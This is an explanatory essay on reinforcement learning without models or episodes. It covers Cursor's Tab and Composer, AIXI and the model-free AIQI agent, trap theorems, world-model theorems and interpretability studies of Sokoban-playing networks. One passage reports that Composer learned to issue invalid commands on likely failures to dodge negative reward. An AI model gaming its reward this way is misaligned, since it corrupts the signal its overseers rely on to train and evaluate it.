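Tab learns without a simulator but still in episodes, each consisting of one suggestion and the response to it and lasting perhaps a few seconds. Cursor said that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or more than 4,600 per second. At that rate, it would take little more than two seconds to collect the 10,000 episodes that the robot needed to average out a hundred irrelevant choices.

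Short episodes make credit assignment easy by leaving out later effects. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a hidden bug and spends an hour finding it the next week. Tab still receives a reward of 0.75, with nothing subtracted for the lost hour. The blocked door example has the same problem, and data from more users cannot correct it.

Cursor has since applied the approach to longer interactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes training Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, on users' reactions to its work. Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. The company says that it still trains such agents in simulated coding environments, but that users are harder to simulate accurately than computers.

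Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing an invalid command when a task was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid commands. Cursor corrected the problem by counting those examples as failures. The agent needed only a reliable difference in reward to learn this behavior, not a model of the user.

### The case for longer streams

Most language-model agents answer a request and carry little into the next one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue that learning should move beyond such short interactions. They expect future agents to learn from streams of experience that last for years, and to pursue goals whose results appear long after the actions that caused them. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and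 adjust its advice to what worked.

They give two main reasons. First, human-written data limits an agent to what people already know, while experience can reveal something new. Second, an agent that optimises only its immediate response has no reason to accept a worse result now for a better one later. The programmer's hidden bug is an example of the second problem, because only a longer stream would connect the bug to the suggestion.

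"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives stronger evidence for learning from experience than for learning from long streams of it. One of its main examples, AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. Each proof attempt ends, can be restarted at will, and does not damage the next. AlphaProof shows how much an agent can learn from trial and error when it has both episodes and a perfect simulator.

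Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised a related doubt in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared learning from one final outcome to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single result is the only feedback on every step that led to it. This problem grows with the length of the stream. If the health assistant learned only from monthly outcomes, it would receive 12 per year from one person, and collecting 10,000 would take over 800 years.

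The agent could instead collect 10,000 outcomes in a month from 10,000 people, but it would then treat each person's month as an episode and miss harm that appeared in the second month. Value functions can shorten the wait for an outcome if early signs predict it. A model of how sleep responds to exercise can also shorten the wait. Silver and Sutton expect agents to plan with models that predict the consequences of their actions, so they are arguing for continuous experience, not for learning without a model.

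They also see the slowness of the real world as a possible safety benefit, since an agent that must wait for results cannot improve itself arbitrarily fast. But the same delay is the main practical obstacle for a model-free learner. The successful systems so far have avoided it through frequent rewards, short interactions or many users at once.

### The cases compared

The "simulator" column shows where each policy gathered its experience. Any tuning done in simulation is noted separately. A pretrained policy or a reward classifier doesn't count as a learned model.

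| Case | Terminations | Resets | Simulator | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leave no Trace*, simulated robots | Attempts had a step limit | By a second policy, with outside help when it failed | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, robot hand | No natural endings; two policies took fixed turns | None from outside; a second policy disturbed the objects | No | No |
| *A Walk in the Park*, legged robot | At a tilt of 30 degrees | By a separate policy; people redirected the robot | Only for tuning | No |
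| *DayDreamer*, legged robot | None at falls | None; people moved the robot at the edge of the area | No | Yes |
| Farrahi and Mahmood, robot arm | None | No timed resets | Only for tuning | No |
| *RL Token*, robot arm | A person labelled the end of each attempt | Needed between attempts | No | No |
| YouTube recommender | Rewards counted for 4 to 10 hours | None | No | No |
| Cursor Tab | After each suggestion | None; new requests came from many users | No | No |

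## Is there an ideal agent that learns without a model, as AIXI learns with one?

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in the early 2000s, is an idealised model-based agent. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asks whether there could be an "AIXI of model-free learning", equally intelligent but without an explicitly learned model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls this a long-standing open problem and proposes an agent called AIQI as an answer.

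### What AIXI computes

At each step, AIXI chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the whole history of actions and percepts. AIXI starts with a prior, which gives every computable environment a positive weight w(ν), and combines them all into a mixture ξ:

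ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Environments that predicted the past badly get less weight in the mixture's later predictions. After a history h, AIXI takes the action a with the highest Q*(h, a), which is the expected discounted return under the mixture if AIXI takes a now and acts optimally afterwards.

AIXI can learn from a situation that never recurs. If the tidying robot crams the hall cupboard on Monday and the door jams on Tuesday, AIXI gives more weight to environments in which overfull cupboards jam. It can then take the jam into account when it next considers cramming a cupboard, even if the rest of the flat has changed completely. It needs neither episode boundaries nor ergodicity to do this. However, no computer can run AIXI exactly, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs.

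AIXI also has no guarantee that it will ever act well. Suppose a robot running AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 at every step while it stays on its dock. Its prior gives 90% of the weight to a world where leaving the dock means zero reward forever, 9% to a world where leaving means a reward of 1 at every step forever, and 1% to all other computable environments. Leaving is worth at most 0.10 per step in expectation, while staying is worth at least 0.495, so the robot stays. The first two worlds are identical on the dock, so nothing the robot observes there can shift weight from one to the other. If leaving would have given a reward of 1, the robot loses half of the possible reward forever.

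This is an instance of a general limit. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between its expected return and the best available return shrinks to zero. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that, when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee even a final gap below 1/4 in all computable environments. Demski similarly complains that the policies AIXI learns have little to recommend them except that they are optimal according to AIXI's own beliefs.

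### Trying every policy

AIXI assumes that some program describes the environment. In *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber (2011) instead search directly for the best policy that a program can carry out, and the environment need not be computable. In each epoch, their method, ODPS, takes the first N programs from a list of all programs, lets each control the agent for E episodes, and averages each program's results. It then runs the program with the best average for X more episodes. N, E, X and the computing time per decision all grow without limit.

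E must grow faster than N, because the chance that at least one of the N averages is misleading is at most proportional to N/E. X must grow faster than N × E, so that the share of episodes spent on testing shrinks to zero. Under these two conditions, the average reward converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve.

For this proof, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber require every task to end and restart from a fixed distribution of starting states, and require the mean and variance of the time to termination to stay below some limit under all policies. A single episode can still be arbitrarily long, as in a task that ends with probability 1/100 at every step. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber add that their requirement corresponds to the usual assumption of ergodicity. Demski is therefore partly right that ODPS assumes ergodicity, and Kim and Lee are partly right that it assumes episodes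 of bounded length. But the task determines where episodes end, and ODPS gives each policy more and more of them, so Demski is wrong that ODPS cuts experience into longer and longer episodes that are not really separate.

ODPS therefore doesn't remove the need for episodes, and its search is extremely slow. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tested it on a maze of 49 states where the agent sees one bit at each step and 30% of its moves have the opposite effect. They limited the search to tables that choose between two actions based on the latest observations. The best policy uses three observations and was number 128 on their list, so it entered the search in epoch 13. In early epochs, a few lucky episodes made poor policies look good, but performance was stable after about epoch 20. The number of possible tables grows from 256 for three observations to 2¹⁰²⁴ for ten.

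### A learner that undoes its own changes

An older method does without episodes. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, rejects the idea of repeatable trials and writes that "life is one-way". His learner is a program that chooses its instructions at random, according to probabilities it can change. Some instructions act on the world, others alter the probabilities, and one ends a series of alterations and submits it for testing. A fixed procedure then compares how quickly reward has arrived since different changes began. For a change that began at time t₁, the rate at time t is

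(R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁)

where R(t) is the total reward up to time t. The latest change survives only while its rate is higher than the rate since the previous surviving change or, if there is none, the rate over the whole lifetime. Otherwise the procedure restores the old probabilities.

Suppose the robot earns 10 in its first 100 steps, makes change A and earns 20 in the next 100, then makes change B and earns 40 in the next 100. At step 300, the rates since B, since A and since the start are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.23, so the procedure keeps both changes. If the robot then earns only 1 every 20 steps, the rate since B falls to the rate since A at about step 433, and the procedure undoes B but keeps A.

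The learner needs to control when testing begins, because a change followed by a single unrewarded step has a rate of zero and would fail an immediate test. The learner can delay the test until a change has had time to bring reward, but the rate includes the delay, so waiting too long lowers it.

Demski regarded this as progress because the method requires neither episodes nor ergodicity. But it guarantees only that the average rate of reward since each surviving change is higher than the rate since the previous surviving change. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this doesn't show the change caused the improvement. It also doesn't show that the policy is close to optimal. Restoring the old probabilities doesn't reverse the agent's effects on the world either, so the robot would still be at the bottom of the cellar stairs.

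Demski's counterexample subtracts the time t from the reward at every step, so rewards fall steadily whatever the agent does. The average amount subtracted since step t₁ is t₁/2 higher than the lifetime average. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, no improvement can add more than 1 to the average, so the procedure undoes every change made from step 2 onwards, even the improvements. Demski says AIXI would have no problem here. Every policy loses the same amount at each step, so their ranking doesn't change.

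However, AIXI's usual definition requires rewards between 0 and 1, and the rewards in this example fall without limit. In a bounded version, the bonus could shrink evenly from 0.5 to 0 over the first 1,000 steps and then stay at 0, which would delay learning but not prevent it. Suppose the robot finds a way to earn 0.2 more per step and adopts it at step 500. Its average bonus was 0.375 before the change and sinks towards 0 afterwards, which outweighs the gain, so the procedure eventually undoes the improvement. The improvement survives if the robot makes the change at step 5,000, because the average bonus before then was only 0.05.

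Dividing the reward at step k by k is more damaging. A robot that collects half of the available reward averages 0.026 per step over its first 100 steps. If it then learns to collect all the available reward, it receives 0.0099 at step 101 and less at every later step, so the procedure undoes the change at the first test. AIXI could still recognise the better policy, because its mixture includes environments where rewards shrink whatever the agent does. But by step 1,000 no policy can receive more than 0.001 per step, so the learner's loss per step becomes negligible.

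A lasting loss requires conditions that keep changing. If good and bad periods alternate and each lasts ten times as long as the one before, the procedure tends to discard useful changes made late in a good period. Harmful changes made late in a bad period can remain until well into the next bad period. Schmidhuber argues that without prior knowledge, no learner can tell a change in the task from a delayed effect of its own actions. AIXI's prior supplies such knowledge by giving some explanations more weight than others.

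### Predicting returns from the whole history

AIQI keeps AIXI's Bayesian mixture but uses it to predict returns. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, was an intermediate step. It learns models of the environment and of its own behaviour, and takes the action it predicts will give the highest return if it then behaves as usual. It doesn't search through plans, but it still predicts percepts. AIQI predicts only the return that follows an action, so it is model-free in the usual sense, although predicting returns may itself be a kind of modelling.

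The return that AIQI predicts covers a fixed horizon of H steps:

R = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

The factor 1 − γ keeps R between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds R down to a multiple of 1/M, so R can take only M values. With γ = 0.5, H = 3 and M = 10, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give R = 0.625, which rounds down to 0.6.

A return-predictor takes the history and a possible next action, and assigns a probability to each of the M possible values of the return. AIQI has a large class of return-predictors with prior weights, and raises the weights of those that predicted past returns well. To do this, it inserts the actual returns into the history next to the actions they followed. But the latest returns are not yet known. With H = 3, the return for the action at step 12 depends on the rewards at steps 12, 13 and 14, and the agent has to choose again at step 13.

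AIQI therefore inserts returns only every N steps, where N is at least H. With N = 4, the prediction at step 13 uses the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9, which are all complete by then. The prediction at step 14 comes from a second mixture, which uses the returns from steps 2, 6 and 10. AIQI rotates through four mixtures in this way, and each mixture's earlier targets are all available before its next prediction.

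Let ψ(z | h, a) be the probability that the mixture gives to return z after history h and action a. The estimated value of the action is

Q̂(h, a) = Σ z × ψ(z | h, a)

With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks at random from all the actions. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that for any ε above zero, with suitable settings, its expected return eventually stays within ε of the best available, with probability 1. The environment can depend on the entire history, and it need not repeat a state or stop changing.

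The proof has three steps:

1. AIQI's predictions converge to the true returns of its own behaviour, because the mixture contains the correct return-predictor.
2. The action it prefers is therefore almost the best one to take now, assuming it behaves as usual afterwards.
3. If that is true at every step, along every possible course of events within some distance, then no long-term plan can do much better either. Discounting makes whatever lies beyond that distance negligible.

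The third step requires random exploration because AIQI must predict accurately even what would follow actions it rarely takes. Exploration gives every sequence of actions some chance of occurring. N must also exceed H, because the proof involves possible futures that extend beyond the latest known returns.

This guarantee is highly theoretical. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it requires a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 possible returns, 1,307 mixtures and at most one random choice in 10,000 steps. With four possible actions, the proof applies only once the predicted probabilities are within about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ of the true ones, and it doesn't bound how long this takes. It also assumes a perfect Bayesian learner that never forgets and has unlimited computing power, much as AIXI does.

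In one respect, the result is stronger than anything known for AIXI. A pessimistic prior may keep AIXI on its dock forever, whereas AIQI will eventually leave by chance and can learn from what happens. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's expected return in AIXI's mixture eventually comes within ε of the best possible, so it approximately meets the standard that defines AIXI. Adding the same random exploration to Self-AIXI lets them prove that it is near-optimal without the unjustified assumptions of an earlier proof.

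### What AIQI needs in exchange

AIQI's guarantee requires discounting that shrinks the weight on future rewards by at least some constant factor per step, so it does not cover average reward. A robot that acts once per second needs a discount factor γ of about 0.9999997 to count a reward one month away at half its value. For ε = 0.1, the theorem then requires about 370 million possible returns. The model-based agent Inq has a similar limit. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with a bounded horizon, but left open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could be.

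The class of return-predictors also has to contain one that correctly predicts the agent's own returns, a condition known as a grain of truth. To predict the return from picking up a stack of plates, the robot has to predict whether it will carry them carefully, which depends on later choices it will make using the same mixture of predictors. A mixture of all computable return-predictors is not computable, so the returns of an agent that uses it may not match any predictor in the class.

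Kim and Lee solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random, and AIQI must break ties at random for the same reason. AIXI avoids this problem in its usual setting because it doesn't have to predict itself. Demski wanted results that don't assume a grain of truth, and AIQI doesn't provide them.

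AIQI also can't always learn from another agent's behaviour. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can learn to act optimally from the experience that another agent generates, then AIXI can. Kim and Lee show that AIQI may fail to learn even nearly optimal behaviour this way. In a household version of their example, wiping the table earns 0.3. Carrying a stack of plates to the kitchen takes several correct actions and earns 1, or 0 if the plates fall. A robot running AIQI watches a clumsy robot that succeeds with the plates 15% of the time. AIQI correctly learns that starting to carry the plates was worth 0.15 to the clumsy robot, so it prefers to wipe the table. AIXI learns how the plates respond to each action, and can work out that carrying them carefully earns 1.

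This weakness arises because AIQI predicts the returns of whatever behaviour produced its data. Q-learning is also model-free but learns off-policy, so it could learn the right choice here with a table of states. AIQI learns from whole returns because a general environment has no table of recurring states to update.

### Experiments in small games

Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an existing approximation of AIXI. Both predict with context tree weighting, which efficiently mixes many predictors that use different lengths of recent history. MC-AIXI-CTW uses it to predict percepts, then simulates possible futures before every action, running 200 simulations per action in two of the tasks and 40 in the third. AIQI-CTW uses it to predict the return of each action and takes the action with the highest predicted return.

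The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and a grid of 16 squares with a goal. Each experiment had eight runs. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time in all three, because it takes far less time to make each decision. MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally in these tasks but needs orders of magnitude more computation. Kim and Lee shortened its runs and reduced its simulations in the grid to keep the running time manageable.

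The results show that AIQI-CTW takes less compute to run. They don't show that it learns more from the same experience, because it ran for 100,000 steps per task while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000. AIQI-CTW also used N = H and only 9 or 13 possible returns, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The horizons were 2, 4 and 12 steps, too short to test credit assignment over long delays.

### An optimal agent in a trap

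The earlier two-door argument showed that no learner can be sure of avoiding a trap it cannot foresee. AIQI's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it compares the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve. Once a robot has locked itself in the room without rewards, every policy earns zero, so the gap between the robot's policy and the best one is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap is acting optimally.

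They also prove that strong asymptotic optimality can lead agents into traps. Whatever an agent has seen, some computable environment fits its experience but would give it a higher reward for something it no longer tries. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent can never permanently stop trying anything. The exception is an agent that can already secure almost the maximum reward forever, since nothing else could earn it much more. The theorem assumes that this is impossible in the true environment.

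Suppose each inspection of the cellar stairs carries a 1% risk of a destructive fall. The robot's chance of surviving 1,000 inspections is about 0.004%, and if it never gives up inspecting, it is certain to fall eventually. It can escape this only if it stops getting chances to inspect, for example because it has locked itself in a cupboard. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an advanced agent that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its ability to act. They conclude that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

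The theorem is about agents whose gap shrinks to zero, so it doesn't directly apply to AIQI, but AIQI's random choices have the same effect. If AIQI has four actions and chooses at random on one step in 10,000, it takes each action at least once every 40,000 steps on average. If one of those actions would always destroy it, it will survive for at most 40,000 steps on average.

A weaker standard requires only that the gap shrink to zero on average over time. Suppose one of two levers pays off two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A strongly optimal agent must become less and less likely to pull the worse lever at any given step, while a weakly optimal agent may still pull it deliberately, as long as it does so more and more rarely. Cohen and colleagues say their results cover all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including weakly optimal ones. The agents they discuss are model-based,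 so learning a model doesn't remove the danger.

AIXI can escape this for the same reason that it lacks the guarantee. If its prior makes the stairs look bad enough, it will never try them, whether they lead to a destructive fall or to a room full of toys. On the dock, the pessimistic prior kept AIXI at a reward of 0.5, half of what was possible. But if leaving had really meant zero reward forever, AIXI would still have received 0.5, while AIQI would eventually have left and received nothing from then on.

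Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. They prove that in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee decides when to hand over control by estimating how much doing so would change its beliefs about the environment, so a learner without a model would need some other way to decide.

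## Does a model-free learner rely on a model after all?

Demski also argues, in the later part of *The Credit Assignment Problem*, that learning to act always depends on something that has learned to predict. He labels that part of the essay intuitive and conjectural. The argument would apply even if model-free learning needed neither episodes nor a simulator.

### The gradient gap

Suppose the tidying robot predicts a 70% chance that the dirty cup is in the kitchen, then finds it in the hall. The observation is the right answer, so it shows which way to correct the prediction. In Demski's words, predictive learning gets its gradients "for free".

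Suppose the robot searched the kitchen first and received a reward of 6 that evening. The reward doesn't show how much starting there contributed to it. Even if it did, the robot couldn't determine whether to start there again, because starting in the hall might have produced a reward of 4 or 9.

Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. He concludes that a learner needs two parts, one that learns to predict expected reward and one that adjusts the policy towards whatever the first part rates highly. Actor-critic methods fit this description. Demski says a critic still has a "model" flavour because it learns to predict return, even though it isn't trained to predict observations.

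He finds this arrangement inelegant and worries about its consequences. If rewards could influence the predictor, parts of the system might learn to collect reward without contributing anything. John Holland's classifier systems from the 1970s had this problem. They consisted of small rules that passed reward to one another for help, and some rules accumulated reward by activating useful rules while adding nothing. But if the predictor is trained only for accuracy, nothing makes it focus on what matters to the robot, such as cups rather than shadows on the wall.

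The contrast with prediction is also less sharp for a critic than for the robot's guess about the cup. The target a TD critic learns from is partly a guess, because it includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value.

### Closing the gap without a predictor

REINFORCE and GPOMDP do not learn a predictor, but on average they find the right direction in which to adjust the policy. They approximate the reward the robot would have received by choosing differently on Monday, using the rewards it receives on other evenings when it does choose differently.

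Demski grants in the essay that policy gradients mitigate the problem, though their estimates are much noisier and they apparently require assuming ergodicity. He went further in his exchange with Shah, who suggested that a learner with a separate predictor might do better in degree but not in kind. Demski replied that he had not meant this but thought it was right. He also accepted that REINFORCE with decaying credit closes the gradient gap, unless it relies on ergodicity. But ergodicity is a condition on the environment, so a learner that relies on it need not contain a predictor.

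The gradient gap is therefore a good explanation of why critics help, but it doesn't show that learning to act is impossible without one.

### How much of a model is a critic?

Part of the remaining dispute is verbal. The table lists what different methods learn to predict.

| What the learner predicts | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | REINFORCE and GPOMDP without a baseline |
| One number, the average reward | The same methods with an average-reward baseline |
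| Expected return from a state or an action | Actor-critic methods, Q-learning |
| The probability of each possible return, given the whole history | AIQI |
| The next state or observation, and the reward | UCRL2, Dreamer |
| All future observations and rewards, with every computable environment as a candidate | AIXI |

By convention, methods count as model-based starting at the fifth row. Demski's looser sense would include critics, in the third row. Some researchers use the term even more broadly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" covers learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. In that sense, every agent with a policy has a model, so the label "model-free" no longer distinguishes anything.

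Predicting return still differs from predicting states. A critic can value a state at 5 whether the robot is certain to earn 5 or has equal chances of earning 0 and 10. If the owner stops rewarding tidy toys and starts rewarding clean floors, a robot with a model can work out new values from what it knows about the effects of its actions, but a critic that predicts only toy rewards has to learn again.

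The difference shrinks as a learner predicts more kinds of return. Suppose a critic with a discount factor of zero predicts a reward that is 1 if the cup breaks on the next step and 0 otherwise. Its value for throwing the cup is the probability that a thrown cup breaks, which is one entry in a transition model. A set of such critics, one for each possible next state, would be a complete model.

### What an agent's choices reveal

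A policy outputs actions instead of predictions, but its choices across many different goals can also reveal a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that receive a goal along with their observations.

A goal in the theorem is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the length of its longest list. The agent's probability of achieving each goal of depth up to n must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. It must also be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.

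Suppose the robot spills a full cup on 30% of fast carries, and an observer wants to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet either by ringing a bell and then spilling at most k times in its next ten fast carries, or by flashing a lamp and then spilling more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one option and the rest is luck, so an optimal robot picks the likelier one. The chance of at most two spills is 38%, so it flashes the lamp when k = 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it rings the bell when k = 3. The observer sees the robot switch at three spills in ten and estimates the spill probability as 0.3.

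Richens and colleagues repeat this for every transition. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and an optimal agent, the limit is 0.065 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible, the limits are 0.09 and 0.03. So even an agent that fails often must encode accurate probabilities if its failure rate is no higher on long enough goals.

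The bound is weak for rare events. If one fast carry in 1,000 breaks the cup, the error at a depth of 101 could be 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. A robot could be competent in this sense without distinguishing a rare accident from an impossible one. The theorem does not cover environments with traps, because they are not communicating.

### Agents that the theorem leaves out

The method needs choices across many goals. A robot whose only goal is to deliver full cups may always carry them carefully. That is the best policy whether fast carrying spills 30% of cups or 90%, so we can't infer the spill rate from the robot's behaviour. Most of the learners described so far pursue a single reward, so the theorem doesn't imply that they contain a model.

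The theorem also excludes agents that look only one step ahead. Its bound divides by zero at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For example, if fast and careful carrying spill equally often, either choice is optimal whatever the spill rate. This result covers only what an agent's choices reveal. The critic that predicts whether a cup will break also looks one step ahead, but it outputs the probability itself.

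Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They made the agent more competent by training it on longer records of random behaviour. Even the best-trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

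*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. This condition is needed because an agent that flips a coin between two options succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can ask whether the robot would rather aim for a spill in one fast carry or for several fast carries in a row without a spill. If each fast carry has a 30% chance of a spill, an optimal robot prefers three clean carries (34%) to one spill (30%), but prefers one spill to four clean carries (24%). From those two choices alone, the observer can infer that the spill probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

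The extension to agents that see only part of the state implies, oddly, that an agent's choices must reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails when goals refer only to what the agent observes. A time penalty might also invalidate the result, since the proof lets the agent wander at random until it reaches the right state.

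Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem shows that such an agent must contain a model, but it assumes nothing about training, so a model-free rule could produce an agent that meets its conditions. "Contain" also has a weak sense here. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would qualify, although it would never compute a prediction. They acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

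### Signs of planning in Sokoban

Researchers have looked for planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using an actor-critic method and no model of the game. The network has a memory grid that lines up with the board, and it processes each position several times before moving. After a billion steps it solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate possible futures.

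Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra computation time. Their network trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Planning would produce these results, but so might a large collection of learned rules of thumb.

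In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter that square, if it ever did. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network had apparently computed much of this information itself.

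Together, the predictions for all squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved as the network kept processing the same board.

To test whether the routes affected behaviour, they designed levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's memory by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

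| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route: learned patterns | Random patterns | Box takes the long route: learned patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the learned patterns did better in every comparison. The routes also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a poor one.

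### A transition rule in the weights

Two other studies examined a different network of this design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes paces in cycles, which gives it more time to compute, and training encourages this behavior.

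In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how the network builds the plan. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, 59 of which store planned movements. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means the agent plans to push a box right from that square.

The connections between these channels encode where each push leads. If the plan pushes a box right from one square, the connections raise the number on the square to its right, where the box would arrive. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that stop the route. These negative numbers can also spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model.

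They tested this account by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but it could then solve a level 40 squares wide. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

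This is much better evidence of a model than the theorem could provide, because it identifies a rule about what pushes do and shows that the network uses it. The theorem doesn't cover Sokoban, since a bad push can be irreversible. However, the network's design made such a rule easier to learn, because the network applies the same calculation to every square, and in Sokoban the effect of a push depends only on nearby squares. Guez and colleagues found that a network with an ordinary memory in place of the grid solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

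### Choosing actions and assigning credit

These networks trained in episodes, on simulated levels, with a critic. They show that a network can learn how its environment works from reward, but not that it can do so without restarts or without any predictor in the learning rule.

These results also don't show that credit assignment needs a model. The Sokoban network uses its transition rule to choose moves, while the actor-critic method determines how to change the network after a reward arrives. The method doesn't need a transition rule, and the network hadn't learned one when training began.

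The two may become connected later. In the design from Guez and colleagues, the policy and the critic share most of the network, so the critic can draw on the plan when it estimates return. A network that has learned where a push leads might estimate the value of that push more accurately, which would improve the feedback that trains the policy. The training rule would still be model-free, because the term describes how the rule computes its updates, not what the trained network represents.

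## Does learning in episodes describe agents in nature, and what aims does it produce?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski says that evolution, markets and animals don't learn in unrelated episodes. If he is right, episodic learning describes a laboratory setup, not agents in nature. He also suspects that episodes affect the aims a learner develops.

### Evolution and markets

One could try to describe evolution in episodes by treating each lifetime as an episode and the number of offspring as its reward. Demski objects that this leaves out parenting and grandparenting, which help descendants reproduce but mean having fewer offspring of one's own.

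Suppose a careless type of animal has six young, of which a third survive to breed, and a caring type has five, of which three-fifths survive. Each animal breeds once, without a mate. Starting from one animal of each type, the careless line produces 6, 12 and 24 young over three generations, while the caring line produces 5, 15 and 45. Counting offspring at the end of the first lifetime would rank the careless type higher, even though the caring line soon outnumbers it. Counting only the young that survive would correct this, but it would still leave out the help a grandmother gives her grandchildren to survive.

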